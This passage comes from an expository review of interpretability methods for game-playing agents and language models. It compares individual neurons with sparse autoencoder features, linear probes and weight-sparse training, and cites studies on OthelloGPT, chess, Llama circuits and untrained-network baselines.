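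Some of the remaining features had clear roles. Feature 55 was active when the player was moving left along the bottom of the screen, and it made the agent less likely to turn back. Feature 1410 was active when the player was losing its last life, a moment when no action can affect the score. DuPlessie concludes that the network must have stored this concept in superposition, but doesn't report whether any single neuron was active at the same moments.

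The SAE was also not very sparse. It kept 50 of its roughly 400 live features active on every frame, so the average live feature was active on around 12% of frames. DuPlessie considers features active on more than 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable.

DuPlessie (2025) studied 24 networks in a follow-up, *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, and found that SAEs trained on the best players consistently had 400 to 550 live features, close to the number of neurons. The game may need only about that many features, or something may discourage these networks from using superposition. DuPlessie also suggests that the SAEs may have failed to learn well. The Heist result, in which SAE features behaved much like the original channels, fits the first two explanations better.

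### Scoring features against known boards

Board games allow a stricter test because code can check what each feature should represent. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 SAEs on OthelloGPT and another 500 on a similar network that predicts moves in human chess games. They scored them in two ways:

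- **Coverage** takes each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", finds the single feature that matches it best, and averages these best F1 scores.
- **Reconstruction** uses all the features that indicate a fact with at least 95% precision on one set of games, then tests how well they rebuild the board in another set.

These are the best scores for pieces on squares:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
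|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that most facts don't have a feature of their own. For example, a feature that is active only when a knight is on f3 and the king has castled would reliably indicate the knight but miss it in many other positions. It would score poorly on coverage but still help with reconstruction.

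Linear probes did better on every measure, as expected, because they train on the right answers. Unlike probes, an SAE can find features that nobody specified in advance. For example, one chess feature was active whenever a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood.

Board games may also be unusually difficult for SAEs, which assume that few features are active at a time. This assumption holds much less well in Othello. After 30 moves, 34 squares hold discs, and the network must keep track of all of them at once. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that some 128-dimensional activations in an Othello network needed close to 128 active features, compared with 10 to 20 for a 512-neuron layer in a language model.

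The design of the SAE matters too. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) compared eight designs on OthelloGPT, each with roughly 180 to 260 of its 8,192 features active at a time, and found reconstruction scores from 0.464 to 0.938. They also tried to detect illegal moves inserted into games by measuring how far the activations shifted between consecutive moves. Measuring these shifts in the best SAE's features instead of the raw activations raised the AUC from about 0.68 to 0.75. A linear probe trained on examples of legal and illegal moves reached 0.94.

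### The case for neurons

Some of the evidence against neurons came from measuring the outputs of a transformer's MLP layers instead of the neurons themselves. These layers compute neuron activations and then mix them to produce an output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons with SAEs used the mixed outputs, which have the same drawback as the numbers in BERT's sentence summaries because no non-linear function acts on them one at a time.

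Arora and colleagues, mainly at Transluce, looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that are enough for a particular task. Their task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". Using neuron activations instead of mixed outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with SAEs. With all other MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B fixed at their average values, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly full performance.

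They also studied how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Some of the neurons involved had descriptions related to Texas, and suppressing them made the model name the capitals of other states. Another neuron appeared to promote capitals in general. Changing this one neuron's activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

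These are causal results for single neurons, but even a small circuit can be hard to interpret. The Dallas circuit had 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked out by hand 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Another advantage of neurons is that they account for all of a layer's activity. An SAE always leaves some reconstruction error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a standard remedy, adding the error back so that the model's outputs stay the same, but anything the model does with the error remains unexplained.

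### Training networks to have readable units

Instead of untangling a finished network, researchers can try to train one that is easier to read. Bricken and colleagues attempted this by allowing very few neurons to be active at once, and found that the neurons could still be polysemantic. They explain why with a single neuron that is either on or off. It has to help predict the next token from four equally likely features, each of which calls for a different token:

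- If the neuron is on for one feature, the model is certain a quarter of the time and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82.
- If it is on for two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

Training prefers the lower loss and so prefers the neuron that mixes two features, even though there is no superposition.

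Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections instead. They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss.

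One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes.

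*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights and reports that a large share of them could be explained in weight-sparse models but not in an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues still found polysemantic units, particularly in more complex tasks. Their models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. That rules out using the method on the largest language models, but it might be practical for an agent as small as the LunarLander one.

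### Features from untrained networks

A serious problem for SAEs is that they can produce interpretable features from networks that have learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports training SAEs on language models with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the resulting features often scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models.

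One reply is that the features from random and trained networks are different. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, even in late layers, whereas those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) likewise found only small similarities between the two sets of features. A network with random weights still receives real text, in which any given word is rare, and may pass this sparsity on to the SAE.

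Karvonen and colleagues give a stronger reply for games. Their SAEs on untrained networks scored only 0.01 and 0.08 on reconstruction, so a test based on known facts about the board does separate trained networks from untrained ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the SAE instead. When they kept each feature's direction close to a random starting point, interpretability fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. But "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so training could still determine up to 36% of a direction's squared length (1 − 0.8²). With fixed random directions, one SAE design accounted for 58% of the variation in activations, compared with 85% after normal training. Learning the directions therefore matters, even if some common scores barely reflect it.

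Their test on artificial data is harder to rebut. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

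Features also depend on the SAE's training run, whereas a trained network's neurons are the same for everyone who studies it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds, and in one large example only 30% of the features were shared. They recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the network uses.

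### Choosing between them

For a small agent, neurons are the better starting point. A person can read all 64 neurons in a LunarLander layer, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would only add more units to read. The case for an SAE is stronger in wider networks, since neurons in wider LunarLander networks matched concepts less well and Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, has 239,616 MLP neurons, too many for a person to read. But the 512-neuron Ms. Pac-Man layer suggests that width alone doesn't justify using an SAE.

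The architecture matters at least as much in choosing between single neurons and learned combinations. A transformer's residual stream, the representation it passes between layers, has no privileged units like ReLU neurons or Sokoban's gated channels, so probes or an SAE make more sense there. Both approaches can suit the same network. OthelloGPT, for example, has rule-following neurons as well as a representation of the board that probes can read.

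If researchers can already define the concepts they care about, a linear probe will usually detect them better than neurons or SAE features. SAEs are most useful when there are many unknown concepts and few are present at once, which may be true of large robot-control models. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) justifies using an SAE by arguing that such a model represents far more quantities than a layer has dimensions. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trained an SAE with 2,048 features on 500 attempts at robot tasks, to look for patterns associated with success and failure. Those attempts provide many activations but only 500 outcomes, so a rare kind of failure may appear in only a few of them.

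A direct comparison in game agents would take little compute. Researchers could calculate Karvonen and colleagues' coverage score for a layer's neurons, for an SAE trained on those neurons, and for both in an untrained copy of the network. Cao and colleagues needed 8 to 16 hours to train their SAEs but only minutes for each of their other measurements, so it makes sense to score the neurons first.
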